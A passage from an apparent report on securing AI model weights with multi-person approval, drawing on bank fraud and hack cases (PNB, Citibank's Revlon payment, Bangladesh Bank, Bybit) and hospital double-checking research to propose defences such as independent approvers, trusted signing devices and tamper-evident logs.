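PNB had not connected SWIFT to its core ledger, so employees had to type each guarantee into the ledger by hand. If they did not, the bank's books showed no debt. The people who sent the messages therefore also controlled the record that would have exposed them. One of the bank's external auditors told Reuters that auditors could not have detected the fraud because it was off the books. An employee of Modi's group said in a statement that Shetty accepted the original application documents and handed them back a few days later, which would have left the bank without those originals in its files.

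SWIFT's own log of messages provided a second record. PNB's rules required the branch to check this log against the ledger every day, but the branch did not. The bank's investigators concluded that this check alone would have exposed the fraud at the start. The regional office should have received a report on these checks every month, but in 2017 it received only two of the twelve and still certified that the branch complied. Senior inspectors visited ten times between 2010 and 2017 and reported no problems.

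The Reserve Bank had warned about this weakness. According to ICC, it found that most banks could not verify whether each outgoing SWIFT message about trade finance matched an underlying letter of credit, a related kind of guarantee. The Reserve Bank gave banks until February 2017 to reconcile the letters of credit they had sent over SWIFT. The first of the 150 letters behind PNB's losses in the Modi case is dated February 9 of that year. A thorough check that month would probably have uncovered the older unrecorded letters and prevented most of the 150.

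For model weights, the equivalent of the ledger is the list of approved requests, and the equivalent of the SWIFT log is a record of what left storage. A developer should have the storage servers or network equipment produce the second record automatically, and put it under the control of a team that neither requests nor approves access. Every large read of the weights should match an approval. A missing report should also trigger an alarm, because an office that accepts two reports out of twelve is failing to check the records.

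The comparison also has to be much faster than a bank's. At one gigabit per second, a terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy. Copying a quarter of the file, which RAND warns may be dangerous enough for some models, takes about 33 minutes. A daily check would find the theft after it was complete, but one that ran every few minutes could interrupt it. Better still, the storage system could refuse to release the file without a matching approval. According to an Ernst & Young partner quoted by Reuters, many private Indian banks had something similar in 2018, having linked SWIFT to their own software so that sending a letter recorded it automatically.

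### Two accounts are not two people

An approval system can verify that two different accounts approved a request, but not that two different people did. If each approver independently has a 1 in 100 chance of being corrupt, requiring two approvals cuts the risk to 1 in 10,000, but only if both approvers keep their passwords private. If one of them knows both passwords, that person can act alone, and the risk returns to 1 in 100. If each knows the other's password, either can act alone, and the risk rises to about 2 in 100, twice that of a single approver who keeps a password private.

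Physical security keys make accounts harder to lend, because nobody can send one in a message. But an approver can still leave a key in a drawer for a colleague to use, and will be tempted to when they are the only approver available and are about to go on vacation. A developer that wants to stop credential sharing should ban it and have enough approvers to cover absences.

Shetty and Kharat would not have been independent even with separate credentials. Kharat's uncle told Reuters that Kharat "was just following orders of superiors" and did not understand what he was doing. For this reason, the reporting-line rule for payment keys would bar a manager and a direct report from forming a quorum.

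Approvers of equal rank can also lose their independence. In a group of six engineers who approve each other's requests, anyone who refuses a colleague today may need that colleague's approval tomorrow. Most approvals given as favors are harmless, but they make refusing seem rude, and a dishonest member can exploit that. The PNB case illustrates the danger but doesn't show how common it is, because no court has established who at the branch colluded and who merely obliged a colleague.

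One remedy is to have software choose the approver. If it picks at random from six colleagues, a requester with one accomplice among them has a one-in-six chance of getting the accomplice. But a requester who can withdraw and resubmit the request has a 52% chance of getting the accomplice at least once in four attempts. The system should keep the same approver when someone resubmits a request.

### What rotation can reveal

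The fraud came to light after Shetty retired in May 2017. In January 2018, Modi's companies asked for new letters as old ones were about to fall due. An assistant general manager, Dinesh Bhardwaj, wanted a full cash deposit first. The companies replied that they had used the facility for years, but the bank could find no record of approving such a facility. PNB's first complaint to the police covered eight letters, and within four weeks the count had reached 150.

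A transfer after three years, as the bank's policy required, might have had the same effect in 2013. A mandatory two-week vacation might also have helped. The companies obtained about 1,200 letters in a little over six years, or roughly seven every two weeks, so someone else would probably have received some of the requests during the absence, unless the companies held them back. The Reserve Bank later criticized PNB for being lax about mandatory leave and transfers, in an inspection report described in The Wire's *RBI Spotted a Bunch of Leaky Holes at PNB*. It also said that internal auditors had not commented on the failure to rotate staff, although bank policy required them to. The Reserve Bank wrote this with hindsight, and its report a year earlier had been much milder.

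Replacing one person does not always stop a fraud. Supriya Sakhare, who took over some of the import work, said in a statement that her supervisor told her in December 2017 that Modi's group had asked the branch to keep issuing letters without ledger entries, as Shetty had done. The British judge named this supervisor among those apparently involved in the fraud. If the supervisor had handled the requests alone, the fraud might have continued after Shetty retired.

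Rotation is less likely to expose a theft of weights than a fraud like the one alleged at PNB. The alleged fraud needed constant upkeep, because new letters had to repay the old ones, and it collapsed when someone else took over. A thief who has copied the weights has nothing to maintain while away. Rotating approvers for weight access mainly helps by giving them less time to form a corrupt arrangement and making it harder for an outsider to know whom to bribe. Mandatory leave is still useful against smaller, repeated abuses, such as an engineer regularly approving a friend's unauthorized experiments.

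### The case for approvers who know the work

All of this favors approvers from outside the team, but there is a good argument against them. Colleagues who work with the weights every day know which requests make sense, while a lawyer or an auditor may see only that the form is complete. PNB's history gives this argument some support. Regional managers, visiting inspectors and external auditors all missed the fraud, and the person who challenged the companies in January 2018 was a manager who knew what a letter of undertaking required.

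But Shetty also knew the work, and so did the colleagues who sat near him for seven years. Bhardwaj knew enough to see that something was wrong and was willing to refuse a valuable customer. The outsiders were more independent, but most of them looked at a ledger that omitted the transactions, or accepted certificates without the supporting reports. Their failure is better evidence against remote checking of incomplete records than against outside approvers.

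A developer could require one approval from inside the requester's team and one from outside it, and give each approver checks that don't require the other's expertise. The teammate would judge whether the work needs the access requested. The outsider would confirm with the requester, through a separate channel, that the request is genuine, and check that the destination and number of copies match an approved project.

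The outside approver for changes to interface code needs to be an engineer. Rotation can supply some of these approvers, because engineers who have moved off the storage team can still understand its code but no longer need its members to approve their requests. They may still have friends on the team, so someone who left a year ago makes a better second approver than someone who left a week ago.

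## Citibank's Revlon payment: three approvals of a mistaken transfer

On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but it sent them almost $900 million, most of it the bank's own money. Three people had approved the payment under a procedure the bank called "six-eye" review. All three were honest but made the same mistake, whereas the approvals at Punjab National Bank failed because, according to investigators, the people behind them were colluding.

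### Three fields on a payment screen

Citibank administered Revlon's $1.8 billion loan (Seward & Kissel, *Down to the Wire*, 2022), collecting the company's payments and passing them on to the lenders. A federal district court in New York reconstructed the error in its 2021 opinion, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. Some lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for part of a newer one, so the lenders were to receive interest early. The easiest way to do this in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. The principal (the sum borrowed) would then go to an internal "wash account" and stay in the bank.

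Flexcube sends principal to the lenders unless the user overrides this in the PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND fields. The bank's manual instructed staff to enter the wash account in all three.

The maker, who entered the transaction, and the checker, who reviewed the entries, both worked for Wipro, an outsourcing company in India. The approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. The maker entered the wash account only under PRINCIPAL, which all three believed was enough. The checker saw nothing wrong and emailed the approver for the final decision, noting that the principal was set to the wash account. The approver replied that it looked good and repeated that the principal was going to the wash account.

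Before the payment went out, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank and required confirmation to continue. The warning didn't help because it gave no amount. Some funds were supposed to leave the bank, so a correct payment would have triggered the same warning.

Staff noticed the mistake the next day in a routine review, but the approver at first suspected that the wash account feature had malfunctioned. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), while others refused to return more than $500 million. The district court let those who refused keep the money, but a federal appeals court vacated that judgment in September 2022 and held that their defense did not apply.

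### Repeating a check is not the same as checking independently

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US organization that works to prevent drug errors, defines an independent double check as one in which two people examine the same work separately and neither knows what the other found. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* gives a counterexample in which a nurse holds up a syringe, states the dose and asks a colleague to check it. The colleague then expects to see that dose. Researchers call this a primed check. The note in the checker's email primed the approver in the same way.

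Even without the note, the approver might still have approved the transfer, because the same screen would have been read with the same wrong belief about what the fields did. ISMP separates errors that arise within one person's head, such as a slip in calculating a dose, from errors that arise from the surroundings, such as a confusing label. A second person will rarely make the same random slip but may easily misread the same label. The Revlon error came mostly from the surroundings, because the field's name wrongly suggested that it alone controlled the principal.

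A more independent check would have compared the total of the outgoing payments with the $7.8 million that was supposed to leave the bank that day. The total was more than 100 times too large, and a reviewer could have seen that without knowing what FRONT and FUND meant.

In a system that protects model weights, an approver adds a new check by comparing what the system is about to send with what the project plan requires, such as 40 gigabytes of test data going to a named server. An engineer who only reads a colleague's configuration file and agrees that it looks right is repeating the colleague's check.

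### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose each of three checkers misses 20% of faulty requests. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of faulty requests (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if the same screen misleads all three, they miss the same requests, and together they still miss about 20%.

Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose a confusing screen or a common misunderstanding hides 10% of faults from everyone, and checkers miss the remaining faults independently. For the same individual miss rate of 20%, each checker must miss one in nine of the visible faults. Two checkers together then miss 10% + 90% × (1/9)², or 11.1%, of all faults.

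| Faults invisible to everyone | Missed by one checker | Missed by two | Missed by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 20% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 20% | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

When 10% of faults are invisible, a third checker lowers the miss rate by only one percentage point. Giving the second checker a different source of evidence could lower it far more, because some of the invisible faults would become visible. The individual miss rate is the same in every row, so a developer cannot tell from one approver's record which row describes its own process.

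### Two more errors at Citigroup

In April 2024, Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee caught it 90 minutes after it posted, after noticing a problem with the bank's account balances (Fortune, 2025, citing the Financial Times). The bank reversed the credit several hours later, and no funds left the bank, according to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025). Lang (2025), in *Bank error in your favor*, reports that Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024.

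The third employee was looking at balances, where an error of that size is hard to miss, while the first two had been looking at the transaction. The case therefore doesn't show that three checkers are better than two. The timing is also a problem for anyone hoping to copy this check, because 90 minutes is long enough to steal a large part of a model's weights.

The other error happened at Citigroup's London trading business on May 2, 2022. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of shares typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. This created a $444 billion order covering 349 stocks.

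The trader checked the value in only one field. A data feed was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings. Only 18 were visible without scrolling, and reading them all would have meant going through 40 screens. Most were soft blocks, which the trader overrode together with one click. But 65 were hard blocks, which no trader could override, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the UK's other main bank supervisor. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. A last box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

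Later controls suspended most of the rest. The firm still sold $1.4 billion of shares in the 14 minutes before the trader canceled the order, and lost $48 million. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

The teams responsible for monitoring also failed to act in time. One was covering for colleagues on leave and did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. Another used software that had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team did not send an email about the incident until 20 minutes after the cancellation. The trader found the mistake by opening a separate risk system, which showed a fast-growing short position of $800 million where there should have been a long position of more than $1 billion.

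Nobody else had to approve this trade, so the case is about warnings rather than second approvers. The PRA noted how easily traders could click through the pop-ups. Approvers read the same kinds of pop-ups, and people who see many harmless warnings learn to dismiss them all (alert fatigue).

### What hospitals have measured

Failures at banks show how a check can go wrong but not how often checks work. Better measurements come from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to verify certain drugs before giving them to a patient.

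*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found not enough evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm compared with a single check. Ten of the studies were observational, two were randomized controlled trials and one was a randomized simulation. The review rated three as good quality. Of these, one found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one measured only whether staff followed the policy.

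One reason may be that few of the checks are independent. Johanna Westbrook, a health systems researcher at Macquarie University, led an observational study of more than 5,100 drug administrations by 298 nurses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required independent double-checking for nearly 70% of them. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) reports that nurses made independent checks in 1% of cases and shared information during the check in 93%. The study found no association between double-checking and fewer errors. This is good evidence against primed checks but little evidence about independent ones, because there were so few.

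Westbrook's group later tested independent checks in a randomized simulation with planted errors. Experienced nurses caught significantly more errors with independent double-checking than with single checks, but nurses with less than five years' experience did not. Nurses were also 10% less likely to detect an error when working in pairs than when checking alone. Westbrook attributes this to social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task.

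If knowing that others are also checking cut each checker's detection rate by a tenth, from 80% to 72%, three otherwise independent checkers would together miss 2.2% of faults (0.28³) rather than 0.8%. One person working alone would miss 20%, so loafing appears to be a smaller problem than shared misunderstanding.

ISMP is more favorable to double-checking. It cites a 1998 study of drug dispensing in which an independent check caught 95% of errors, cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.25%. But other studies on its list found much lower detection rates, down to 15% for drugs meant for the wrong patient when nurses used a checklist that did not prompt them to verify identity. Time pressure may also matter. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that a double check could still have intercepted, all of which reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, the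 nurses checked the faulty step and did not recognize the error.

These studies all concern honest mistakes. Someone trying to steal weights will make the request look as ordinary as possible, so approvers would probably catch theft less often than they caught these mistakes, though nobody seems to have measured it.

### Remedies for careless approval

The simplest remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. If checking a request properly takes ten minutes, an approver who receives 40 a day would need almost seven hours and will start to skim. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, having no second nurse available and believing the check was unnecessary made nurses less likely to double-check as required. Westbrook cites a US pediatric intensive care unit that removed mandatory double-checking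 for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase. This is evidence that a unit can drop such checks safely, but it doesn't show that the remaining checks improve as a result.

A developer could reduce approval requests by moving routine research to interfaces that never release the weights. It could also approve a nightly backup once, for a fixed destination and size, instead of every night. The storage system would then have to reject any backup with a different destination or size.

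Approvers also need a plain description of what a request will do. The Revlon warning should have given the amount. For weights, "Copy 1.2 terabytes, the complete model, to a server outside the company" is far better than a file path and a job number. The evidence for specific prompts is fairly strong. In the wrong-patient simulation study on ISMP's list, a checklist that told nurses to verify the patient's identity raised detection from 15% to 80%.

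Plain statements do not always work, however, since the London trader clicked OK on a box that displayed $196 billion. To get approvers to read the numbers, the system could ask them to enter the expected size and destination from the project plan before it shows the request's details. It would refuse to continue if the entries did not match the request. At Citibank, an approver who typed $7.8 million would have stopped the payment. This design follows ISMP's principle that the second person should not know the first person's answer, but it is less well tested than checklists. It also depends on a trustworthy display, because attackers who control the software can show approvers a falsified request, as happened at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

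Hard limits work even when nobody is paying attention. The FCA found that a hard block on the total value of an order would have canceled the entire London trade. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since 2013, most recently at $4 billion, but the firm did not extend it to London until 11 days after the error. The FCA's finding is a reconstruction of one case, not an experiment, but it is convincing because the mechanism is simple. ISMP likewise ranks barriers and computer alerts with hard stops above manual double checks.

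A hard block works only if its limit is low enough. The firm already had a hard block of $2 billion per stock in London, which the FCA judged too high to be effective, and later cut it to $250 million. Even the $4 billion limit on the total would let through an order 69 times the size of the one the trader intended. In March 2020, because of market volatility, the firm also loosened another control, which suspended trading in a stock after its price moved by a set percentage. It raised that percentage from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed the change for more than two years. A developer that raises a limit for a special project should set a date for the increase to expire.

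For a developer, the obvious hard limit is RAND's cap on the total data that can leave the weight servers. Approvers should not be able to waive it by approving an ordinary request.

Planted test requests can show a developer whether its approvers are reading, which none of the above does. A security team would submit a request that approvers ought to refuse, such as one to copy the weights to an unlisted server, and the system would block it even if they approved it. Hospitals and pharmacies already measure checking this way. In one 2001 study on ISMP's list, researchers planted errors in medication carts and pharmacy orders, and checkers caught 95%. *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a more recent simulation, reports weaker checking. Participants performed a median of one of the seven items in a double check, and only 55% identified an incorrect drug. These studies show that planted errors can measure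 attention. They do not show that testing improves it, although approvers who know that any request could be a test have a reason to read.

A small number of tests can reliably detect only a high miss rate. If approvers catch all 20 planted requests, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate they would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. If they catch 100 out of 100, it could still be as high as 3%. A developer with seven approvers would have to combine their results over a year or more to reach 100 tests.

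The tests can also measure shared mistakes if two approvers separately receive each test request. Suppose each approver misses 20 requests out of 100. Their errors look independent if they miss about four of the same requests, but if they miss 15 of the same requests, most of their errors have a common cause, and the developer should change what the approvers see before adding a third.

Refusal rates are easy to collect but harder to interpret. Suppose that 1% of requests are faulty and approvers catch 80% of those. In 1,000 requests there should be about eight refusals, and the chance of none is about 0.03%. But if only one request in 1,000 is faulty, the chance of no refusals is 45%, so their absence is weak evidence that approvers are failing to check. The developer does not know the true rate of faulty requests, so it needs the planted tests to interpret the refusal rate. Setting a target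 would make the rate less informative, because approvers could meet it by refusing harmless requests. Counting the requests that approvers questioned or sent back for correction would be more useful, as would looking at long code changes that were approved within a few seconds. Zhao and colleagues found some support for this sort of monitoring, as studies reported that continuing feedback and barcode-supported audits made nurses follow the checking rule more often. They also described the evaluations as limited and inconsistent.

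### Is an unread approval still worth having?

Someone could object that an approval has value even if nobody reads the request. An employee planning a theft knows that a second person will receive the request and might read it. An outsider who has stolen one account cannot act with that account alone. If something goes wrong, investigators have a record that names both people.

The first point is partly right. A small chance that someone will check a request could deter an employee with a career to lose, especially from minor abuses. It is less likely to deter a foreign state's agent who plans to leave the country, and it doesn't prevent honest mistakes. The protection against stolen accounts also disappears once approvers accept every request without checking it, because an outsider with a stolen account only has to submit a request and wait.

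A record of requests is useful, but the system can log who asked for what, and when, without a second person's approval. Adding the approver's name mostly identifies someone who failed to read the request. Citibank knew exactly who had approved the Revlon payment and still spent two years in court over the money.

Unread approvals also do harm, because other people rely on them. ISMP warns that a requester who believes someone else will catch any mistake may take less care. A manager who sees two signatures may decide that no further control is necessary. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, found that nurses met a two-signature rule with checks that were "performative at best". Nurses said they lacked the time and staff to do more, and that checking familiar drugs again seemed pointless.

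A developer that wants only a witness can have the system notify a second person automatically. That person could object but would not have to click anything. The log would record a notification rather than an approval, so nobody would mistake it for a check when deciding how else to protect the weights.

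## Bangladesh Bank and Bybit: approval systems in the attackers' hands

At Punjab National Bank and Citibank, the approval software ran as designed and the people using it caused the losses. In two other thefts, outsiders took over the software that carried the approvals. Hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 by sending payment orders in its name. In 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by misleading its approvers about what they were signing. US authorities attribute both thefts to North Korea. A leading AI developer has to plan for such attackers, because RAND's highest security levels cover attacks by states.

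### How the hackers sent Bangladesh Bank's orders

Bangladesh Bank keeps reserves in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and orders payments from it over SWIFT, the messaging network that Punjab National Bank also used. According to Shields's *Criminal Complaint* (2018), an FBI agent's affidavit against a North Korean programmer, hackers sent the bank's employees emails from a fictitious job applicant, and in early 2015 at least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file linked in them. The hackers stayed in the network for most of a year. On January 29, 2016, they moved toward the system that processed the bank's SWIFT messages. The affidavit had to establish only probable cause, a far lower standard than proof of guilt.

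The hackers' access to the SWIFT system let them impersonate the employees authorized to create and send payment messages. Banks often divide this work between a maker and an authorizer, but an intruder who can impersonate both can complete both steps alone. A New York Fed executive said the hackers had acquired valid credentials, according to Fortune (2016). The payment orders came from the bank's own computers and passed SWIFT's authentication, although nobody at the bank had approved them.

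Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019) against RCBC, the Philippine bank that received most of the stolen money, gives a detailed timeline. The hackers waited until Bangladesh Bank had closed for its Friday and Saturday weekend, then logged in at about 8:36 p.m. on Thursday, February 4. They sent 36 payment orders worth nearly $1 billion. The New York Fed rejected 35 of them because they lacked the name of an intermediary bank. The hackers added the missing details and resent 34.

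That left the Fed with 35 correctly formatted orders for about $951 million. It paid five, worth $101 million, and held back the other 30, though accounts differ slightly on the numbers. Bentley (2016), in *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million*, reported that the Fed had initially rejected all 35, including the five it later paid.

### What stopped the other payments

The Fed's checks were meant to keep it from making illegal payments, not to catch thieves. The Daily Star's *NY Fed responds, defends its role* reports how the Fed explained them to a member of Congress. Once SWIFT has authenticated an order, the Fed's software checks the formatting and looks for links to sanctioned countries or people. An employee reads an order only if it fails one of these checks, and the vast majority pass.

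The 30 orders, worth about $850 million, failed the sanctions check by luck. According to BusinessLive's *How New York Fed fumbled over the Bangladesh Bank cyber heist* (2016), the address of a Philippine bank in the orders contained the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of a tanker and a shipping firm that the US had sanctioned over Iran. The match led Fed staff to examine the orders, and they decided not to pay before asking Bangladesh Bank what the payments were for.

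A spelling mistake saved another $20 million, which the Fed had already sent toward Sri Lanka. The hackers had written "fundation" in the recipient's name. Deutsche Bank, an intermediary, and a Sri Lankan bank both contacted Bangladesh Bank about the error, according to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*. The other four payments, totaling $81 million, reached accounts in false names at an RCBC branch. Most of that money passed through casinos and is still missing.

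### An empty printer tray

Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT software stored a copy of each message in a database and printed confirmations. According to Shields, the hackers used malware to interfere with both, then used other malware to delete the evidence.

On Friday morning, a bank official found the printer tray empty and could not print the messages manually. "We thought it was a common problem just like any other day," the official said in a police complaint quoted by Insurance Journal (2016). The bank sent its first requests to stop the payments at 5:05 p.m. on Monday, nearly 90 hours after the first payment left New York.

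Comparing the SWIFT log with the ledger would have exposed the fraud at Punjab National Bank. An employee who made the same comparison at Bangladesh Bank on Friday might have found nothing wrong, because the hackers could alter both records.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) alleges that the group customized malware to the network of each bank it attacked, to send SWIFT messages and conceal the transfers. In 2017, the hackers moved about $60 million out of a bank in Taiwan, according to Radio Free Asia's *US Charges Three North Korean Spies for Attempted Cybertheft of $1.3B Worldwide*. SWIFT has since introduced mandatory security controls for the systems that banks connect to its network.

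### What Bybit's signers approved

Bybit kept a large part of its cryptocurrency in a multi-signature wallet, a program on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together). The wallet moves funds only after a set number of people have signed the transaction, and Bybit required at least three. Each signer has a private key, a secret number used to compute a signature from the transaction's exact contents. Only the holder of the key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it.

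Bybit's signers used Safe{Wallet}, another company's web interface, which prepared each transaction and collected their signatures. According to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), the hackers compromised a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and altered the code that the website sent to users' browsers. The altered code behaved normally for everyone except Bybit.

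On February 21, 2025, Bybit's signers opened what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets. When a signer approved it, the altered code swapped in a different instruction to sign, then restored the original description so that the next signer also saw the expected transfer. The instruction they signed replaced the program that controlled the wallet with the hackers' own, which allowed the hackers to take everything in the wallet. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blames a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor.

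The signers may have had one more chance to notice. A hardware wallet is a small device that stores a signing key and can show on its own screen what it is about to sign. It is not clear exactly what Bybit's devices displayed. Rivas and colleagues reproduced the two transactions on common equipment and found they looked similar because both contained long strings of code. The most important difference was in a single field that gave the type of operation. Bybit had legitimately approved a transaction of the dangerous type a month earlier, so even a signer who noticed the field could have thought it was normal. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers trusted the website and did not carefully check what they signed.

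After the hack, Bybit (2025) said that two outside forensic firms had found no sign of a compromise in its own infrastructure. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) said that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in the wallet program or the website's source code. Both statements can be true, because the hackers changed the copy of the website's code that reached Bybit.

The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* reports that Bybit's staff realized something was wrong only after the funds had moved. By August 2026, the company had recovered about $48.4 million, roughly 3% of the loss, and exchanges and custodians had frozen another $30.5 million (Bybit, 2026).

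### Bypassed approvers and deceived approvers

At Bangladesh Bank, the hackers acted in the approvers' names while the approvers were at home, whereas Bybit's approvers signed with their own keys. Better training could therefore have helped Bybit's signers, but not the bank employees, who never saw a request. A fourth approver would have helped little in either case, because the hackers could have impersonated another bank employee or shown another Bybit signer the same false page.

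Better key protection would not have been enough at Bybit either, because the hackers never needed to steal the keys. After the theft, the exchange adopted hardware security modules and multi-party computation, which lets several people produce a signature without anyone assembling the whole key. It also introduced an authorization procedure that security experts supervise from start to finish, according to Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025). The supervision addresses what went wrong more directly than the new key technology does, provided the supervisors don't rely on the same website as the signers.

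The New York Fed and Bybit's wallet program each released the money after checking that the orders were authentic, but neither could check that a person had understood and approved them. The Fed knew that the messages came from Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT connection, and the wallet program verified that three valid keys had signed.

Four design requirements follow from these failures. The table gives a judgment of what each could have done.

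| Requirement | At Bangladesh Bank | At Bybit |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals made on separate, trusted devices | Would probably have blocked the orders | Not enough alone, since the signers used their own keys |
| Display of what will actually execute | No help, because no approver was involved | Would probably have exposed the substitution |
| Record that the system's administrator cannot edit | Could have revealed the theft on Friday morning | Already existed in the blockchain, and helped only with tracing |
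| Delay before an irreversible action | Time to compare the orders the Fed paid with those it held | Time to notice that the instruction was not a transfer |

To test the requirements on model weights, suppose an engineer asks to copy a complete model to a new data center, and two other people must approve. Hackers control the website where staff make and approve requests, and have administrator rights on the server behind it. They want the storage system to send the weights to their own machine.

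### Approvals on separate, trusted devices

In a simple approval system, each approver logs in to a website and clicks a button. The website then sends the storage system a message that two people have agreed. The storage system relies on that one machine, much as the Fed relied on Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT terminal. Hackers who control the website can therefore defeat dual control by sending the message without involving any approvers.

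The developer can prevent this by giving each approver a device with its own signing key. The approver signs the request on the device, and the storage system checks both signatures itself before it releases anything. The website only carries messages, so hackers who control it can block or delay a request but cannot forge an approval. Each request also needs a unique number and an expiry time. Otherwise, the hackers could save the signatures from an approved request and submit them again later.

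In the example, the hackers' own request now fails because they have no valid signatures to attach. They would have to compromise two approvers' devices or the storage system itself. The protection depends on the devices being separate in practice, so company laptops that share one update system would not qualify. A device that only displays and signs requests is harder to attack, and using devices from two manufacturers would reduce the risk that one flaw affects both.

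After the theft, Bangladesh Bank and the New York Fed tried a simpler separate channel. Before acting on a SWIFT request from Dhaka, the Fed had to phone one of two or three Bangladesh Bank officials whose voice samples it held. Such a call would have stopped the fraudulent orders unless the hackers also controlled the phones. But Fortune (2016) reported that the Fed wanted to end the calls because they delayed genuine transfers. Software can now imitate voices convincingly, so a signature from a trusted device is better confirmation than a familiar voice.

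The Fed's complaint about delay matters less for a developer. A central bank makes payments all the time, but copying a complete model should be rare enough that an extra step for each approver adds little burden. The burden would be much greater if the developer required that step for every small research task.

The storage system still has to keep a list of whose signatures count, and an administrator who can add a key to that list can become an approver. The developer therefore has to control changes to the list at least as carefully as access to the weights.

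### Display of what will actually execute

Hackers who cannot forge approvals can try the method that worked at Bybit. They wait for the engineer to submit a genuine request, then send the approvers' devices a request with a different destination while the website still shows the correct description. If the devices show only a long string of characters, the approvers will probably sign the altered request.

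The device therefore has to generate its description from the exact data it is about to sign, rather than accept one from the website. For example, the approver might read that the device is about to authorize one complete copy of a named model to a named data center. If the hackers have changed the destination, the description will show the new one.

A readable display helps more when several people have to sign, because one refusal is enough to stop the copy. Suppose, for illustration, that two approvers each have a 5% chance of spotting a substitution in a string of code, and that they notice things independently. The attack gets past both about 90% of the time (0.95²). If a clear description raises each person's chance to 50%, the attack succeeds 25% of the time.

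Approvals are easier to protect for weights than for cryptocurrency, because a copy request needs only a few fields. Bybit's wallet could carry out almost any instruction, including one that replaced its own program. Rivas and colleagues argue that a simpler wallet, limited to the transfers Bybit needed, would have allowed readable messages and removed the feature that the hackers used. An approval system for copying weights could likewise accept only a fixed form listing the model, destination, number of copies and expiry time. If no field could run code or change permissions, attackers could not hide a change to the rules in a copy request.

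Hackers who control the company's directory of servers could also attach the name "Dublin data center" to their own machine. To guard against this, each approver's device can hold a list of registered destinations with a public encryption key for each. The device would then reject the hackers' server as unregistered, even if the approver was not paying attention. Adding a destination to the list would require separate approval. The storage system encrypts the copy with the destination's public key, so that only the machine holding the matching private key can read it.

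Rivas and colleagues also propose a similar automatic check, an internal service that compares each transaction with predefined policies. Fixed rules have an advantage over software that looks for unusual behavior. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* points out that when attackers have gained privileged access through deception, their transactions may look normal. Checking a server against a list of approved destinations doesn't depend on how normal the request looks.

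Changes to interface code are much harder to display. Approvers read source code, but servers run a program built from it, so approving only the source is dangerous. In the Safe{Wallet} case, someone could have read every line of the official code and found nothing wrong, because the hackers had altered what the website delivered.

To close this gap, the developer can have two independently managed machines build the program from the approved source. Each machine computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the result, a short number that changes if any part of the program changes. If the fingerprints match, the approvers sign the fingerprint, and the servers run only the program that has it. This ensures that the servers run what the approvers reviewed, but it doesn't help if the approvers overlooked something malicious in the source.

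### A record that the administrator cannot edit

A log on the approval server is useful for investigating ordinary mistakes, but it is unreliable when hackers have administrator rights there, because an administrator account can alter logs.

The approval server and the storage system should both send every event immediately to a separate machine. That machine would accept new entries but have no command for changing old ones. Its administrators would have no accounts on the other two systems, and vice versa.

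The people who run the log machine could still tamper with the log, but the developer can make tampering detectable. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks its link to the later ones. An administrator could hide the change by recomputing the later fingerprints, but if the log machine sends its newest fingerprint to an outside auditor every hour, the recomputed ones won't match the auditor's copies.

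In the example, the hackers could stop the approval server from reporting, but they could not remove the entries it had already sent. The storage system would separately report any large read of the weights. The developer would also need to treat missing entries as a warning. For instance, each system could send an entry every minute, and an alarm would go off if one didn't arrive. The empty printer tray in Dhaka was a warning of this kind, but it failed because printer faults were common and it appeared on a day off. The alarm has to be reliable enough that staff take it seriously, and someone has to be on duty to respond.

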